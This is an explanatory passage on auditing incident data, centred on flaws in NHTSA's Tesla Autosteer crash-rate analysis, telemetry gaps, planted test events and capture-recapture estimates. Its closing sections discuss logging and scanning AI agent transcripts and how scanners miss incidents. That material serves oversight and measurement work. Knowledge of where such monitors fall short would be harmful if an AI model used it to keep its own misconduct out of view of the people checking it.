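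The range in the table is still too narrow because it leaves out the unknown miles of the other 14,260 cars. If those cars drove an average of about 2,900 miles before receiving Autosteer, their missing miles alone would eliminate the entire 39 percent fall. That distance is not extreme, since the cars with a gap had averaged about 2,600 miles by their last reading before the installation.

### Why the complete cars do not settle the question

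Leaving out the cars with incomplete data gives a 59 percent rise in crashes, but this estimate is imprecise because the remaining cars had only 96 deployments in total. Allowing for chance in those counts, the 95 percent interval runs from a rise of 4 percent to one of 143 percent. Quality Control Systems Corp. puts considerable weight on the result because it needs no guesses about mileage, but says it cannot judge whether even these data are trustworthy.

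The firm also used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors affect the odds of an event. Autosteer appeared to multiply the odds of an airbag deployment by 2.4. But the same model estimated that a car was less likely to have a deployment the more miles it drove, which makes little sense, since each mile is another chance to crash. Crashes may have taken cars off the road for repairs, or for good, so that the cars that crashed drove fewer miles, or the data may be wrong. The odd mileage result probably also inflates the figure of 2.4, because the cars with complete data drove more miles after Autosteer than before it, and the model treated those extra miles as protective. Without the adjustment for mileage, the figure is about 2.0.

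The dataset covers only cars that received Autopilot, so a car wrecked before then would be missing, while one wrecked afterwards would be included. Of the 86 cars with a deployment before Autosteer, 83 were still on the road afterwards, which the firm calls remarkable. If a third of the early deployments among the cars with complete data had wrecked the car, the true number of early deployments would have been 48 instead of 32, and the rise would shrink from 59 to about 6 percent.

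After Autosteer, the complete cars had 1.21 deployments per million miles, while all the other cars together had 0.70. Missing miles can't explain that difference, because NHTSA undercounted the other cars' "after" miles, which inflated their rate. So the complete cars differed from the rest in some other way, perhaps in their age or their drivers, and a change measured on them may not apply to the others.

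Other features also confound the comparison. Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before it released Autosteer, but some of the "before" miles were driven when the cars had neither. Cars of the same models that never received Autopilot would have made a good comparison group, but NHTSA requested no data on them. Using insurance records instead, the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13 percent fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, and no statistically significant effect on other kinds of claim.

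The data therefore don't show whether Autosteer prevented crashes or caused them. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA had already backed away from its claim in May 2018, when it called its comparison "cursory" and said it hadn't assessed Autosteer's effectiveness. Tesla replied to the re-analysis that the data covered only about 0.5 percent of the miles its cars had driven by 2019. That is a good reason not to apply old crash rates to newer cars, but it applies equally to the 40 percent figure that Tesla had been citing.

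### Crashes that telemetry misses

The same 2019 report questions whether Tesla could have known about every airbag deployment, since a fast crash in a rural area might prevent the car from sending any data. NHTSA's documents from April 2024, when it closed a later investigation of Autopilot, confirm such gaps. Tesla's *telemetry*, the data that its cars send by radio, reaches the company only if the car has a mobile signal and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Tesla also receives little data on crashes in which no airbag or similar device fires.

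The fleet's mileage arrives through the same telemetry. A car that loses its signal for an hour can presumably report its mileage later, but a car with a broken antenna may never report its crash. The missing data would then lower the crash count much more than the mileage, making the crash rate too low. NHTSA notes that the rates Tesla publishes are usually based on miles per deployment, so they are subject to these gaps.

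The gaps would distort a comparison less if they affected driving with and without Autopilot equally. For the last quarter of 2018, Tesla reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.6 million without it. Missing reports alone could reverse that order only if Tesla's data captured Autopilot crashes less than 55 percent as often as other crashes, which seems unlikely. Road type is probably a bigger problem, because Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways, which generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

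NHTSA examined the circumstances of individual crashes instead of simply comparing Tesla with other manufacturers, most of which learn about crashes mainly from customers' claims. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the impact. This finding doesn't depend on mileage, so missing mileage data can't distort it, but crashes with usable data may differ from the others.

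Telemetry can also fail inside the company that receives it. Claims Journal (2025) reported in August that NHTSA was auditing Tesla because it had filed some crash reports several months or more after the crash, although they were generally due within one or five days. NHTSA said the cause was a problem with Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed.

NHTSA's letter to Tesla that October, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists more than 100 such reports. It requests a list of every outage since August 2021 that might have affected crash reporting, including faults in databases and in the cars' communication equipment. It also says that some of Tesla's data sources "were not identifying incidents as intended" and that the company had gone back through the older data. NHTSA asked whether that work was complete and which sources might still have gaps.

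Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), sent the same day, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of that response secret "in perpetuity". The company says the material reveals how it identifies incidents and assesses its own data sources. An outsider would need that information to judge which months of crash data are complete.

Outsiders can still find some of the gaps by comparing two editions of NHTSA's public crash file, downloaded a few months apart. This won't reveal crashes that never reached the file, but it will show those added late. If crashes from a given month keep appearing long after the deadline, the first edition was incomplete for that month, and a chart made from it would have shown an improvement that never happened.

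### Checking the totals

The simplest check on a finished dataset is to compare its totals with a figure from the original source. For a car, the miles before and after an installation should add up to the latest odometer reading. In the Tesla data, the 8,881 cars with a gap had 85.9 million counted miles, but their odometers showed about 145 million. This check would have revealed that 41 percent of the miles were missing.

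Totals within a dataset should also agree. NHTSA's spreadsheet contains a second summary with 84 and 189 deployments instead of 86 and 192, and Quality Control Systems Corp. found no explanation for the difference. The negative mileage in the table above comes from 11 cars with no latest reading, where the formula subtracted the earlier reading from zero. These faults were too small to affect the result, but a negative distance is a reason to inspect the formula, which had a much larger fault.

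Two documents can give the same total but describe it differently. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports that the agency set aside 489 of the 956 alleged Autopilot crashes because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. A companion document published the same day shows that the 489 include the 131 indeterminate crashes mentioned earlier and 75 that involved a beta version of FSD. Someone who read only the *ODI Resume* might treat all 489 as evidence that Tesla's technology was not involved.

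The next check is to look for events with no recorded exposure. The Tesla data has 18 airbag deployments before Autosteer in groups of cars with no "before" miles. Leaving out these deployments reduces the 39 percent fall to 22 percent, and using only cars with counted miles in both periods reduces it to 11 percent. Neither figure is a good estimate of Autosteer's effect, but a result that changes this much when the obvious mismatches are removed is not reliable enough to be a headline finding.

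The opposite fault is exposure without records, as when a robot's log stops but its later robot-days stay in the dataset. Analysts can list each robot's days with exposure but no log records and compare that list with the shift plan.

Evaluators can compare complete and incomplete cases on any field that both have. In the warehouse, the robots with missing logs may be older or work at the busiest docks. If they also have more incident reports per day than the other robots, the missing logs probably cover more collisions than the same number of available logs.

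### Planted events and comparisons that should show nothing

A planted event is a test case whose details the analysts know in advance. Inserting failures into transcripts, as Apollo Research did, tests the people or models that apply the labels. A planted robot collision can test the whole process, from the sensors to the finished dataset.

Suppose the warehouse manager arranges 20 gentle collisions with a padded post during ordinary shifts and writes down the robot and time of each. The staff file reports as usual, and the analysts process the data without knowing which collisions are tests. If 14 of the 20 end up on the right robot-day, the process has a sensitivity of about 70 percent for such collisions, with a 95 percent interval from 46 to 88 percent. Tracing the six missing collisions back through the process is often more useful than the percentage. It might show that the staff reported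 all six but the analysts discarded two as duplicates and matched four to the wrong robot.

Planted events must be easy to remove from the log afterwards, or they will raise the recorded collision rate. They also tend to be gentler than real accidents. Hitting a padded post won't cut a robot's power, so the test can't show whether the log would survive a violent collision. Staff may also report more conscientiously if they know about the test.

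To check telemetry, a company could send an artificial crash record through each of its data sources every day. If the record didn't appear in the crash database the next morning, engineers would know the source had stopped working. This would catch the kind of failure NHTSA described in its letter to Tesla, provided the artificial record took the same route as a real one, but it wouldn't detect broken antennas.

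Analysts can also test their method on a comparison that should show no difference. For Autosteer, they could compare crash rates before and after a date on which nothing happened to the cars. They could also take cars that never received Autopilot and compare their crash rates before and after October 2015, when Tesla released it. A large fall in either comparison would suggest that the method, or some other change, was producing the effect.

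A related test deliberately removes part of a complete dataset. In the 5,714 cars with complete data, the crash rate rose by 59 percent after Autosteer was installed. If an analyst deletes half of the miles these cars drove before Autosteer but keeps all of their airbag deployments, the same calculation gives a fall of 21 percent. Missing mileage can therefore easily turn a rise into a fall, whether or not the 59 percent figure is right.

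Random splits test whether an analysis understates its uncertainty. Analysts can divide the 200 robots into two groups at random, compare their collision rates, and repeat this 1,000 times. At the usual 5 percent level, about 50 of the comparisons should appear statistically significant. If 200 comparisons do, the calculation understates the uncertainty, perhaps because a few robots cause most of the collisions and the analysts have treated each robot-day as independent. Random splits won't reveal the fault in the Autosteer data, because they spread the missing miles evenly over both groups.

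### Having someone else rebuild the dataset

If a second analyst rebuilds the dataset from the original records and written rules, without seeing the first analyst's code, the two will often make different choices where the rules are vague. Comparing their datasets row by row shows these differences even when the totals match. For example, if each analyst finds 40 collisions but only 31 are the same, they disagree on 18 labels.

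Quality Control Systems Corp. carried out part of such a rebuild. It had to infer NHTSA's rules from the numbers, and found two cars to which the agency had apparently applied a different rule than it had to similar cars. Neither the investigator nor the reviewer responded to the firm's invitations to discuss the findings. Because the firm worked from the file Tesla had supplied, it could find out how NHTSA had treated the blank fields but not why they were blank, and it would have inherited any errors Tesla made when extracting the data.

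Outsiders may lack the data to check further. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports on a case in which The Washington Post sought Tesla's crash records from NHTSA. The judge ruled that the crash narratives and the hardware and software versions are confidential because publishing them would harm Tesla's competitive position. NHTSA had not shown such harm for the data on whether a car was operating in conditions its system was designed for. Without the narratives and versions, outsiders cannot check how a crash was classified or sort the crashes by software release. A company could let an auditor rebuild the dataset under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the number of disagreements between the two versions.

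### Estimating the events that nobody recorded

All of these checks start from some record of an event or its exposure. *Capture–recapture* estimates how many events appear in no record. Biologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later checking how many animals in a second catch are marked.

In another invented warehouse, analysts find 60 collisions in the logs, and staff report 40. After matching, 24 collisions appear in both records. The logs therefore contain 24 of the 40 reported collisions, or 60 percent. If they also contain 60 percent of all collisions, the total must be 100:

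estimated total = (found in logs × reported) / found in both = (60 × 40) / 24 = 100

The two records together contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different collisions, so about 24 of the estimated 100 are in neither, by coincidence the same number as are in both. The three counts are small, so the total is uncertain. A standard small-sample version of the formula gives 99, with a 95 percent interval from about 81 to 117.

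The method assumes that the two records are independent, meaning that a collision in the logs is no more likely to be reported by staff than one missing from them. This is rarely true, because a violent collision is both easier to see in the logs and harder for staff to ignore. Suppose there were 40 serious collisions and each record caught 75 percent of them. There were also 200 minor collisions, of which the logs caught 15 percent and staff reported 5 percent.

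| | Collisions | In logs | Reported | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 40 | 30 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Minor | 200 | 30 | 10 | 1.5 |
| All | 240 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

The bottom row has the same three counts as before, so the formula still gives 100, although the true total is 240. The interval from 81 to 117 does not reflect this error because it accounts only for random variation.

Estimating serious and minor collisions separately would give the right totals here, 40 and 200. In practice, though, the number of minor collisions in both records must be a whole number, and the estimate is 300 if that number is 1 and 150 if it is 2. A third record, such as camera footage or repair orders, helps more because analysts can use it to test whether the first two overlap more than they should.

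Dependence can also make the estimated total too high. If staff assume the system already knows about any collision that triggers an alarm, and report only the others, the overlap will be too small. Missed matches have the same effect. If the analysts fail to link six of the 24 pairs, the overlap falls to 18 and the estimate rises to 133. If ten of the 60 collisions in the logs were really someone testing the brakes, and none of those ten had a report, the correct estimate would be 83.

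The overlap between sources of crash records is a poor guide to the number of unrecorded crashes when a report in one source can lead to a report in another. The table of sources in NHTSA's 2024 closing summary lists 702 entries for 467 different crashes, but some of that overlap may exist because manufacturers have to report crashes they learn about from complaints and lawsuits. Estimating unrecorded crashes from overlap works best with sources that record events independently, such as police records and telemetry.

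### What the documentation must record

Readers could have seen most of the Autosteer problem in 2017 if NHTSA had published a page of notes with its chart. For any rate calculated from logs and reports, readers need at least the following.

| What to record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The number of events and the exposure behind every rate, for each group | NHTSA published only the rates, so nobody could calculate an interval or notice deployments without miles |
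| What a blank and a zero mean in each field, and how many units have them | The spreadsheet treated an unknown mileage as no mileage |
| Every excluded unit, with the reason | A crash with too little data is different from one in which Autopilot was off |
| The period covered and the date of the extract | The Autosteer data apparently ended on 8 July 2016, a few months before Tesla changed the hardware in its new cars |
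| The start and end of every outage, for each data source | A month with few crashes may be a month with a broken data source |
| The definition of an event, and the date of any change to it | A new definition can look like a change in safety |
| The original record behind each label, who or what assigned the label, and the results of any checks on it | Analysts can then correct a bad scanner's labels without starting again |

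The notes should also give the code or exact rules for each step, because a description such as "miles before installation" can hide a decision about how to handle unknown mileage.

Documentation is of little use if the records it describes no longer exist. For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues want companies to store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, including any filters. Each entry needs a time, an anonymised identifier for the user and session, and an identifier for the model or component that produced it. Incident reports should give the exact version of the system and settings such as the random seed, so that investigators can try to reproduce the incident. Companies should also log what changed in each new version. If an agent used an outside tool, the report should link to an archived copy of the tool's public documentation from the time of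 the incident, because the tool and its documentation may have changed since.

Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that companies can extend when an incident needs investigation, with longer storage for risky uses such as financial decisions. This limits costs and protects privacy, but analysts have to allow for the fact that the remaining transcripts are not a representative sample. Suppose a company handles 100,000 runs in January and a scanner flags 2,000 of them as possible violations. The company stores the flagged transcripts for two years and deletes the rest after 30 days. If 600 of the flagged runs contain a real incident, an analyst who studies the archive in June will find incidents in 30 percent of the transcripts. If the scanner missed another 400 incidents, the true share across all January runs is 1 percent, but the analyst can't find that out because those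 400 transcripts were deleted.

Keeping a random 1 percent of the unflagged runs for the same two years would solve much of this problem. The sample would hold 980 transcripts, and about four of them would contain an incident that the scanner had missed. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, since the total number of missed incidents could be anywhere from about 110 to 1,000, but they would show that the scanner did miss some. The company can remove personal details from the sample before storing it.

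Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the companies store no inputs or outputs by default. Their runs may still appear in usage totals. An analyst who divides the incidents found in transcripts by all runs would then include runs in which no incident could have been found. The documentation should therefore state how many runs had no stored transcript. When a company deletes transcripts, it should keep a count of the deleted runs by day, model version and scanner result, which takes almost no space and contains no private text.
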